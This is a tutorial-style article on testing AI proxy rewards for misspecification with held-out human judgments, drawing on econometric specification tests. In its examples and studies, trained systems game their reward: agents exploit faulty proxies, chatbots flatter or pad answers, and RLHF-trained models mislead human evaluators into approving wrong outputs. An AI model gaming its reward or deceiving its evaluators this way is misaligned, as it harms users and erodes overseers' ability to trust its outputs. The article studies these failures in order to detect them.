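# Testing a proxy reward for misspecification with held-out human judgment

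## Proxy rewards, held-out judgments and specification tests

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for what people want from an AI system. Developers use one because training needs a score for every attempt the system makes, and there are often millions of attempts, too many for people to judge individually. Training then pushes the system toward outputs that score well, which improves the system if the score tracks what people want. Otherwise, the score may rise without the system getting better, and the training curves will not show the difference.

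One way to test a proxy reward for misspecification is to have people assess a sample of the system's outputs after training, then compare their assessments with the proxy's scores. An assessment that played no part in training or selection is a held-out judgment, written Y below, and the proxy reward is written S. Y and S will almost certainly differ somewhat, since both contain error. Econometrics, the branch of economics concerned with statistical methods, has theory on when such a gap is evidence of a fault. The resulting tests are called specification tests.

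### How a score comes to steer a chatbot

The running example is a chatbot that learns from human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic training process in three steps. Developers first take a language model, which by itself only continues text, and train it on examples until it answers questions. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a second model, called the reward model, to those choices. The reward model gives any answer a single number as its score. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable.

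A policy is a system's rule for choosing outputs. The chatbot is the starting policy before the last step and the optimized policy after it. Developers usually penalize drifting far from the starting policy, which slows the rise in scores but does not change how outputs are scored.

The usual way to fit the reward model assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

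P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

Equal scores give each option a 50 percent chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives it 88 percent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding five points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Subtracting it from a human rating makes sense only after some rule has converted it into the rating's units.

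The score is a proxy in two ways, because the reward model stands in for labelers, and the labelers, working in a controlled setting, stand in for the people who will use the chatbot. Lambert writes that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well the chatbot serves its users. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. The model warmly encouraged a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. He notes that preference data can reinforce such behavior when it gives too much weight to supportive answers relative to accurate ones.

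Scores from AI judges and automatic checkers are proxies too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an AI judge passes its blind spots on to the model trained on its scores, and that an automatic checker of final answers gives full marks to a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it is fabricated.

### Misspecification, random error and reward hacking

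Reward misspecification is a systematic failure of the proxy reward to track what its designers want. The failure must be systematic because any reward model estimated from a finite number of human choices will put some pairs in the wrong order by chance. Wang and colleagues define misspecification as a failure to preserve the true order of preference, so that somewhere a worse output scores above a better one. Taken literally, that definition covers every fitted reward model, so the result of a test based on it would be known in advance.

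Random errors in a reward model's scores cancel out over a large batch of similar answers, but systematic errors do not. Suppose the labelers favored long answers, and the score rises by half a point with each extra paragraph, whether or not the paragraph helps. Scoring ten times as many answers would not remove this bias, and neither would collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same labelers.

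*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts the systematic part into a formula:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here r is the reward, q is the output's true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well r is aligned with q. If α = 0.5, a good plain answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.5. A weaker, showier answer with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 gets 0.75, so training will favor it. The paper also constructs a case in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

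Selection makes random error look systematic. If a developer generates a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer probably won partly because of a lucky error, and its score will overstate its quality on average. This happens even when the reward model has no spurious feature. Scores often rise further than human ratings after optimization, so a developer can't tell from this alone whether the reward is misspecified.

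*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first systematic experiments on misspecified rewards. It used simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and sorted misspecified rewards into three types by the kind of mistake the designer had made. In the traffic examples, the city wants short commutes and, to limit emissions, little acceleration.

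- **Wrong weights** ("misweighting"). The proxy counts both things the city cares about, but penalizes acceleration too lightly.
- **Wrong concept** ("ontological"). The proxy measures congestion by the average speed of the cars, when the city cares about how long people take to get to work.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures speed on highways only, and the congestion moves to local streets.

A chatbot's reward may be misspecified because it gives warmth too much weight relative to accuracy, measures approval instead of the helpfulness its designers intended, or covers only short conversations.

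Pan and colleagues built nine such proxies, trained agents on them, and checked the agents against the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents grew more capable. Those five were three of the four wrong-concept proxies, the only wrong-scope proxy, and one of the four with wrong weights. Nine cases are too few to rank the types by danger.

The same faulty reward could also be harmless in one agent and harmful in another. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, where the proxy reward was average speed, small policy networks learned to merge with only a slight disturbance to traffic. Larger ones learned to stop the merging car on the ramp. This raised average speed because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, but it also raised average commute time because the stopped car never completed its trip.

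The stopped car is an example of reward hacking, in which optimizing a misspecified reward produces outputs that score well but serve the designers badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking should specify how badly the outputs must serve the designers, and should exclude proxies that were never reasonable substitutes for the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates that paper's definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior, and the policy that is best by the proxy must do worse on the true reward than the starting policy did. In the running example, the second condition means that people would have been better off with the chatbot as it was before the last training step.

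A reward can be misspecified before any policy exploits it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this explicit by treating "hackable" as a relation between two reward functions. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, even if nobody has trained either policy.

Their example is a house-cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values these plans at 1 and 2. That proxy is hackable even before the robot is used. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but it never prefers one cleaning plan to another when the owner has the opposite preference, so it is safe in this sense.

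Such safe cases are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the robot may also choose its plan at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is safe only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. *Correlated Proxies* treats this standard as too restrictive. It is certainly too restrictive for a test, because practically every reward would fail before anyone collected any judgments. Measurement is still needed to find out whether a proxy's systematic error is large on the outputs that a particular system actually produces.

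Correlation alone is not enough to test a proxy reward. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each agent they examined, and found reward hacking even where the correlation was strongly positive. A score can go up and down with quality across most answers and still be far too high on the few kinds of answer that the model has learned to produce in training.

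### What a specification test does

Economists have a similar difficulty with statistical models, because a wrong assumption can bias the results without leaving any visible sign. One way to detect the problem is to estimate the same quantity by two methods that should agree if the assumptions hold and disagree if they fail. Hausman and White's encyclopedia entry, *Hausman Tests*, explains that the test compares the gap between the two estimates with the differences expected by chance if the model is right. Hausman (1976) proposed the best-known version in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*.

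For the chatbot, the quantity might be the share of answers that people approve of. One estimate of this share comes from the scores and is right only if the score still tracks what people want, while the other comes from asking people.

Suppose that in the past people approved of 70 percent of answers with scores like those the optimized chatbot now gets. The developers draw 400 of its answers at random and show them to a new panel, which approves of 256, or 64 percent, six points below the past rate. For simplicity, suppose also that the 70 percent is known exactly and the 400 verdicts are independent.

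The null hypothesis is the claim under test. *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing I* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) describes it as the cautious default, which a tester rejects only on compelling evidence. Here, the null hypothesis is that the score still predicts approval correctly on average. If so, the true approval rate is 70 percent and the panel's 64 percent is due to chance.

Whether bad luck could plausibly explain the gap depends on the gap's size relative to the standard error, which is how far a sample's result typically falls from the true value by chance alone. For a share p of n independent verdicts, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.7 and n = 400, it is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points, and the observed gap is 2.6 times as large.

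Under a common rule, testers reject the null hypothesis when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, or about 4.5 points here. The developers would reject it under this rule. Chance differences approximately follow a bell curve, so when the null hypothesis is true, the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors about 5 percent of the time. This false-alarm probability is called the size of the test, or its significance level, and testers choose it before they see the data.

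Power is the probability that the test rejects when a fault of a given size exists. This test will detect the shortfall about three times in four if the true approval rate is 64 percent, but only about 15 percent of the time if the true rate is 68 percent. With 100 answers instead of 400, it would miss even the six-point fault more than half the time. Failing to reject therefore does not show that the reward is free of faults, and Orloff and Bloom tell their students to write "do not reject" and never "accept". A stricter rule, say 2.6 standard errors, would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real faults.

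A rejection means only that luck is a poor explanation of the six-point gap. Several other explanations remain. The new panel may be stricter than the people whose approvals produced the 70 percent, or the prompts may have become harder, so that equally high scores now go with less satisfying answers. In either case the gap is real, but the preference for long or flattering answers that the developers were looking for may not exist. An identifying assumption is a condition that must hold for a rejection to indicate reward misspecification, but that the test itself does not prove. One example is that the new panel applies the same standard as the old one. The developers have to ensure this through how they recruit and instruct the panel, or find separate evidence for it.

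Agreement between the two estimates can also mislead. Hausman and White warn that some faults do not make the estimates differ, so no amount of data will reveal them. If the panel enjoys flattery exactly as much as the original labelers did, both estimates will be 70 percent for a chatbot that has learned to flatter.

Suppose people have judged a sample of outputs, so that each output has a score S and a held-out judgment Y, and on average Y differs from what S predicts by more than chance would explain. Which null hypothesis, method of collecting judgments and identifying assumptions would justify concluding from this gap that the reward is wrong?

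## Stating a hypothesis that a gap can refute

A useful null hypothesis has to allow for two effects that can create a gap between the proxy reward S and the held-out judgment Y even when nothing is wrong with the reward. S and Y may be on different scales, and a policy that favors high scores also favors answers whose scores are high by luck. If the null hypothesis allows for both effects, any remaining gap counts against the reward. The simplest null hypothesis, that the mean of S − Y is zero, allows for neither, so it is false for many rewards that have nothing wrong with them.

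### Scores and ratings have no common zero

Adding a constant to a reward model's scores doesn't change how well they fit preference data. Because people usually compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two rewards that differ only in this way have the same best policy when training penalizes distance from the starting policy, so developers have no reason to set the constants for training either.

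Suppose answers about bicycle repair score between 6 and 8, and answers about grief score between 1 and 3. The chatbot may be equally good at both. If users start asking more about bicycles, the average of S − Y will rise even though no answer has changed.

The size of a point is arbitrary too. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that rescaling a reward affects predicted choices in the same way as changing how noisy people's choices are. If two groups of labelers value answers identically but one chooses more consistently, that group's reward model will produce scores that lie further apart. Developers could make scores comparable across prompts by asking people to compare answers to different prompts, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to avoid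 such comparisons. The scores would still have an arbitrary shift common to all prompts and an unknown unit.

Squeezing the score into the range from 0 to 1 does not make it a probability. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the logistic formula, which converts any number to a value in that range, to the raw scores of a well-known reward model and got 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. That gap of 0.43 came mostly from the score's units. After they fitted a conversion on 100 labeled examples, the same reward model gave more accurate probabilities than either rival method on two of four benchmarks.

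*CogEvol* (2026) reports a similar gap between a reward and human ratings. It describes models that turn a course brief into slides or interactive web pages for students. The reward for web pages combines scores from AI judges with an automatic check of whether the page's controls work. Human raters who could not see the reward also scored 128 generated pages from 0 to 5. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25.

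The team attributes this gap to the rater's greater use of the low end of the scale. The reward and the ratings ranked the pages similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.749, where 1 would mean identical orders. That fits the team's explanation but does not prove it, because a reward that scored every page too high would produce the same two averages and the same correlation.

Before this comparison, the team had rewritten the AI judges' instructions to define each grade more precisely. On one set of 500 pages, the mean score for scientific correctness fell from 4.88 to 3.54 out of 5, while the rank correlation between the full reward and the human ratings rose only from 0.711 to 0.749. A test of S − Y would probably have given very different results for the two versions, although both ordered the pages almost equally well.

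### Choosing the highest score also chooses luck

Now suppose that S and Y are in the same units, and that each score is the judged quality of an answer plus an independent error:

S = Y + e

Let Y and e both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This proxy is unbiased, meaning that if someone picks answers without looking at their scores, S − Y averages zero at every level of answer quality.

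The chatbot now writes 16 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The variance of S is 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept answer's mean score is 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.50.

S is the sum of two parts that behave identically, and quality is one of them, so an answer's expected quality is half its score. An answer that scores 2.50 has an expected quality of 1.25. The kept answers are much better than average, but their expected quality is still 1.25 points below their scores, even though the reward has no fault.

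The size of the shortfall depends on how hard the chatbot selects and how noisy the scores are. Keeping the best of 4 answers instead of 16 would reduce it to about 0.73. With 16 answers and an error variance of one quarter, it would be about 0.4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal variables, which with both means at zero is:

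expected Y given S = S × Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(e))

Statisticians call this pull toward the average regression to the mean. The optimizer's curse is the disappointment that follows from picking the option with the best estimate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this curse in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of tasks. The final score exceeded accuracy on other tasks by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The score was ordinary accuracy, so the excess came from repeatedly picking winners on a small sample, not from a flaw in what the score measured.

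*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the remedy is an estimate that accounts for the noise and leans toward typical values. In the example, this estimate is the calibration function f(S) = S/2. For the kept answers, f(S) and Y both average 1.25. The residual Y − f(S) averages zero at every score, so it still averages zero after the chatbot selects on the score, whether it keeps the best of 4 answers or of 4,000.

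Developers can use this without knowing the variances by having people judge a sample of the starting policy's answers and fitting a curve that predicts Y from S. The curve also converts the score into the rating's units.

### Selection preserves the calibration, but training may not

Choosing the best of n answers uses only their scores. If a good answer and one that scored well by luck both score 2.5 on the same prompt, each has the same chance of outscoring 15 others. Selection therefore doesn't change the mix of good and lucky answers at any given score, so a calibration fitted on the starting policy stays correct.

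This argument holds within one prompt, but the arbitrary constants can break it when developers pool prompts. Suppose half the prompts are about bicycles and half are about grief, and the reward adds 2 points only to the bicycle answers. Among the starting policy's answers, one that scores 2 is usually an average bicycle answer. After the chatbot keeps the best of 16, an answer that scores 2 is almost always a good grief answer, because the winning bicycle answers score 4.5 on average. A single curve fitted to all the starting answers would predict a mean quality of about 0.9 for the winners, but their true mean is 1.25. The test could then reject the hypothesis even though the reward is as sound as before.

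One solution is to subtract the starting policy's average score on each prompt before fitting the curve. This also discards any information in the score about which prompts get good answers, so f must predict that from something else, such as earlier ratings for the same prompt.

Ideal reinforcement learning would also preserve the calibration. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the ideal policy for a fixed reward model and a penalty on distance from the starting policy. That policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Two answers to the same prompt get the same factor if their scores are equal, so the mixture of good and lucky answers at each score again stays the same.

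In actual training, an update to the neural network that raises the score of one answer may change thousands of others in the same way. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems, and its reward was a score from a second model that predicts whether a solution is correct. Among solutions to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong, longer ones scored lower. A high score was still a good sign of correctness in the starting policy's solutions. But a model can also raise its score just by writing less, and when the researchers used the raw score as the reward, the model stopped reasoning. A curve fitted to the starting policy's solutions would have predicted far too high a rate of correctness for the short ones.

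*CogEvol* reports a similar episode with educational games. An early version of the reward scored games from their screenshots, and training produced games with attractive opening screens that did not work when played. The team later rescored that model with a reward that also involved operating the controls. Its score on games had fallen by 36 points out of 100 on the new reward, but by less than 10 on the screenshot reward, which suggests that training had made attractive screenshots a less reliable sign of a working game.

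Accurate calibration at the start does not keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the problem to a change in the data, since the reward model that best fits the starting policy's answers may not be the best fit for the answers the policy writes later. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on past data from a randomized experiment, but the option it rates highest delivers none of the predicted benefit because optimization led to a region with little data.

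### The calibrated null hypothesis

The null hypothesis that allows for both scale and luck is:

For the optimized policy, the mean of Y − f(S) is zero, where f is the calibration function fitted on the starting policy.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, proposed and tried out a test of this hypothesis for AI judges. They point out that the hypothesis holds exactly when the average quality predicted from the scores equals the average quality people find. They also stress that it can fail even when the prompts are unchanged, because a new policy may write in a style that the judge overrates.

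In the first section's example, the scores implied 70 percent approval and the observed rate was 64 percent, so the mean residual is −0.06. The mean residual is negative when the scores overestimate approval and positive when they underestimate it.

The calibration must come from the starting policy because common fitting methods force the residuals to average zero on the data they use. If developers fitted f on human judgments of the optimized policy's outputs and then tested it on the same judgments, no gap could refute the hypothesis. The test must also allow for error in the fitted curve.

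Under the earlier rule f(S) = S/2, the hypothesis fails if training teaches the chatbot to end every answer with a compliment that adds one point to S and nothing to Y. The prediction f(S) rises by half a point while people's judgments stay the same, so the mean residual is −0.5. This residual is in the units of Y, so it measures how much the prediction overstates quality.

Testing this hypothesis cannot reveal a fault that f already accounts for. If all of the starting policy's high-scoring answers already contained compliments, f would already reflect how little a high score indicates about human judgment. In the extreme case where S is pure noise, the best prediction would be the same number for every answer, and the residual would still average zero.

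A reward can do harm without making the hypothesis false. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the normal example to errors that are correlated with quality, and shows that optimizing the proxy still improves quality if quality varies more than the error does. Suppose instead that the error has variance 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with Y, so that the proxy tends to overrate bad answers. The correct calibration is then f(S) = −S/4. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 answers gives a mean score of 2.50 and a mean quality of about −0.62, which is worse than picking an answer at random. The null hypothesis is still true, because the calibration predicts the same mean quality.

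Developers can guard against this by checking that f slopes upward and that Y has improved since the start. They can also require that f never fall as the score rises, as Landesberg and Narayan do in the simpler version of their method. In the harmful example, f would then be flat at zero, and the residual of −0.62 would be evidence against the reward. This requirement makes "higher scores do not mean worse answers" part of the hypothesis being tested.

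Extra inputs to f have the opposite effect. Landesberg and Narayan recommend letting the calibration use an answer's length as well as its score, because AI judges often favor longer answers. This makes their predictions more accurate, but a chatbot that exploits the reward by writing longer answers may pass the test, since f has corrected for length. A test of whether the reward itself scores long answers too highly should leave length out of f.

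### Choosing between null hypotheses

Three other null hypotheses are possible, and each suits a different decision.

| Null hypothesis for the optimized policy | Decision it suits | Misspecification it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of Y − f(S) is zero | Whether to rely on the average quality that the scores imply, for example against a release threshold | Faults that f already discounts, and errors that cancel out across answers |
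| The gap has not grown since the start | Whether to continue a training run | Any fault that stays constant during training |
| Higher scores still go with better answers | Which of several answers to keep | Inflation that affects all answers equally |
| Y − f(S) averages zero at every score and in every subgroup | Whether to release the system for particular users or high-stakes uses | Faults that f already discounts in each subgroup |

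Testing for growth in the gap has the advantage of not requiring calibration. Developers compute the mean of S − Y for both policies, using the same prompts and panel, and take the difference. This cancels the arbitrary constants, as well as the panel's strictness if it shifts all ratings by the same amount. The gap can still grow through luck, as in the example with 16 answers, where it grows from 0 to 1.25 with an unbiased reward. Gao and colleagues used a measure of this kind in simulations where a large reward model replaced human raters, and set the starting policy's average score to zero. They attribute part of the gap that then appeared to selection on noise.

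Growth in the mean of Y − f(S) is a better measure. If f comes from the starting policy, this is almost the same as testing the calibrated null hypothesis, because the residual starts at about zero. The two tests differ when f comes from elsewhere. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their reward on answers to mathematics problems by four other models and then froze it. During 100 steps of training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. With 25,600 answers, that gap is too large to be due to chance, so the residual was not zero. But it did not grow, so there was no sign that the model was learning to exploit the reward, which is what matters when deciding whether to stop training. The offset would matter to someone who wanted to publish the accuracy figure.

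Agreement on rankings needs no common scale, provided people compare answers to the same prompt, so it can hold even when calibration fails. Li and colleagues also trained with a corrected version of their score that rewarded a solution if it passed a fixed threshold, which they had set on 512 of the starting policy's solutions. At first, the share of solutions that earned the reward was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points above the share that was correct. By step 300, the difference had grown to between 4.5 and 5.4 points. Over the same period, they found no significant decline in how well the score separated correct solutions from wrong ones. The growing difference would have mattered little to a developer using the score to pick the best of several solutions, but one using it to estimate accuracy would have overestimated it by an increasing amount.

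Selection also lowers ranking accuracy. In the example where S = Y + e, the score orders 75 percent of random pairs correctly. It orders only about two-thirds of pairs correctly when both answers are winners from separate rounds of 16 answers to the same prompt, because the winners' scores lie close together. A fall in ranking accuracy after optimization is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

A score that ranks each policy's own answers well can still rank the policies wrongly. The chatbot that adds a compliment to every answer gains a point on each, so the order of its answers stays the same, but it may now outscore a rival that people prefer. For choosing between two policies, the mean residual of each is more informative than the ranking of either one's answers.

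The strictest hypothesis addresses errors that cancel out. If the scores are ten points too high for medical questions and ten points too low for the same number of coding questions, the overall residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan note that their condition is weaker than the standard medical statisticians associate with Prentice, which requires that knowing the policy add nothing to a prediction of Y once the score and other recorded features are known. They suggest dividing the answers into ten bands by score and checking the residual in each.

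Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward was slightly too low on the full set of training problems. But in a separate run on problems that the starting model mostly failed, it averaged 0.28 when only 17 percent of answers were correct. An average over all problems would not have revealed this overestimate.

Subgroup comparisons can also reveal differences that the designers intended. *CogEvol*'s reward gave zero to 18 of the 128 rated pages because their controls did not respond. Human raters scored 13 of them above zero, with a group average of 0.32 out of 5. The team wanted this disagreement because partial credit for broken pages would have taught the model to produce more of them. A calibration function would map a score of zero to a rating slightly above zero, so the difference would count as a fault only if training changed it.

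With enough subgroups, the strictest hypothesis is false for practically every reward, much like Skalse and colleagues' safety condition. So developers have to choose the few groups that matter to their decision before they see the judgments. For a school chatbot, they might test the mean residual on pupils' questions and on the top tenth of scores, where optimization has been strongest.

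## Getting a judgment whose errors are independent of the reward

A gap between the calibrated score and the held-out judgment Y is evidence against the reward only if the error is not in Y. People also misjudge answers, and training the policy can change how often they do. If the optimized policy writes answers that are more charming or harder to check than the starting policy's, the judges may make larger errors, and the gap will then include their errors as well as the reward's.

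### How a shared error disappears

Let D be the true change in average quality from the starting policy to the optimized policy, in the units of Y. The calibrated scores show a gain of D + b, where b is the proxy's error, and the judges report a gain of D + c, where c is the judges' error. Developers fitted f on the starting policy, so predictions and judgments had the same average there. The mean residual for the optimized policy is therefore the difference between the two gains:

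(D + c) − (D + b) = c − b

The true gain cancels out, so the test measures only b − c, the amount by which the proxy overstates quality relative to the judges. The table shows some of the possibilities. In every row except the third, where the true gain is six percentage points, training has not improved the chatbot.

| What happened | D | b | c | Mean residual | What the test suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
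| Only the reward overstates quality | 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 | The reward is at fault, which is true |
| Reward and judges overstate it equally | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Nothing is wrong, which is false |
| Only the judges err, by missing a real gain | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 | The reward is at fault, which is false |
| The judges overstate it more than the reward does | 0 | 6 | 10 | +4 | The reward is too pessimistic, which is false |

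The main identifying assumption is that c = 0. Judges can satisfy it even if they make mistakes. Random mistakes average out, and a panel that is always too strict does no harm if it is equally strict with both policies and also supplied the judgments for f. But the judges' errors must be "independent" in the sense this test requires, which is that their average error doesn't change with whatever feature training has exploited to raise the score without raising quality.

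The test is weaker when the judges share some of the reward's errors. If they share 80 percent of a six-point error, the gap shrinks to 1.2 points, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many judgments.

Collecting more scores from the same sources does not reveal errors that the sources share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for panels of AI judges. If we count any feature of an answer, such as charm, as part of true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, the scores don't change. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether charm is part of true quality or an error that all the judges share. Settling that takes outside evidence or a further assumption.

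### A panel that erred along with the reward

Estimating c requires a way to tell which outputs are really good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks where this is possible in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training process in the running example. In the first task, a model read a passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already settled the right answer. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

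The researchers used three training rewards. For the reading questions, they used a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and a general one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The third reward gave a program full marks for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts did with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The evaluators were therefore likely to accept an incorrect program that earned full marks.

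For each task, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions and had people judge outputs that the model produced before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

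| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so D was close to zero. Almost all of the rise in approval was therefore judges' error, and c was roughly 6 to 14 points. On questions that both models got wrong (last column), approval rose by 24.1 points with the first reading reward and 18.3 points in programming. If the calibrated reward had risen as much as approval did, the mean residual would have been zero even though the model had not improved.

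Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Lack of effort does not explain it either, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Those programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. Using new evaluators is not enough to make the errors independent, because the general reward came from Chatbot Arena users and the reading evaluators were new recruits.

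In another experiment, the researchers trained models on correctness itself, a reward with no error (b = 0), and had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, training improved the answers but not the explanations, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Here c was negative, as in the third row of the earlier table. A test that relied on these evaluators could have rejected this error-free reward.

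Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce models that mislead people in this way. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages short during training. In about 86 to 88 percent of examples, the remaining text was not enough to determine the right answer. The reward model received none of the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

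They then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the reward, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model or its prompting as well as on the missing text.

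A forum version of the check, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team arguing that such shortening is common in popular training software. The team wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real judges cannot check a long article for every answer.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three settings. Their findings make the original experiment poor evidence about how common shared errors are in well-run training. The experiment still shows that such errors can occur, because the human evaluators approved more wrong answers even though they had the passages. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, while in a shopping benchmark all four kinds of misleading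 language it tracked became more frequent.

### Why a later judgment can be better

Judges and rewards often share an error because both depend on a prediction that the answer can influence. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely says that a certain set has it. The shopper leaves satisfied and gives a high rating. A reward model trained on such ratings will give high scores to the false claim, and so will a new panel that rates conversations as soon as they end.

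In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe this as a difference between foresight and hindsight. A foresight rating reflects the outcome a person expects based on their beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot can change. The person gives a hindsight rating after learning the outcome. The paper's training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate the results of a purchase before collecting feedback.

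The paper includes an experiment with 200 people and 10 shopping scenarios, in which about 100 people used each of two chatbots. One chatbot was trained on immediate feedback from an AI judge, and the other on hindsight feedback from an AI judge. Participants had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

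| Training feedback | Immediate rating (SD) | Hindsight rating (SD) | Drop | Standard error, unpaired | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 (0.94) | 2.65 (1.55) | 1.09 | 0.18 | 6.0 |
| Hindsight | 3.69 (1.05) | 3.71 (1.10) | −0.02 | 0.15 | −0.1 |

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. For the first chatbot, the standard error of the drop is the square root of (0.94² + 1.55²)/100, or 0.18. The drop is six standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The second chatbot's change is about 0.1 standard errors, which is indistinguishable from zero.

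This calculation treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people. The p-values that Liang and colleagues report, 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.90, are close to what unpaired tests on these figures would give. But each participant gave both ratings, so a paired test, which uses each person's own change, is more appropriate. If participants' two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for the first chatbot falls to about 0.14, and the drop equals eight standard errors. Using a paired test matters more when the effect is small.

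A panel that gave only immediate ratings would have considered the two chatbots equally good. But the one trained on immediate feedback left its users worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. Their average utility was −0.16, where 0 means no purchase and −1 means a product that fails the requirement. Users of the other chatbot averaged 0.43. Buyers regretted 64 percent of their purchases with the first chatbot and 23 percent with the second.

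The researchers already knew which products met the requirement, so participants didn't have to wait for the outcome. Developers can also avoid the wait whenever they know the relevant facts. But hindsight corrects only the errors that the revealed facts expose. People who bought nothing received no new information, so if a chatbot had talked someone out of a suitable product, that person's second rating would not have reflected the mistake.

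### What waiting costs

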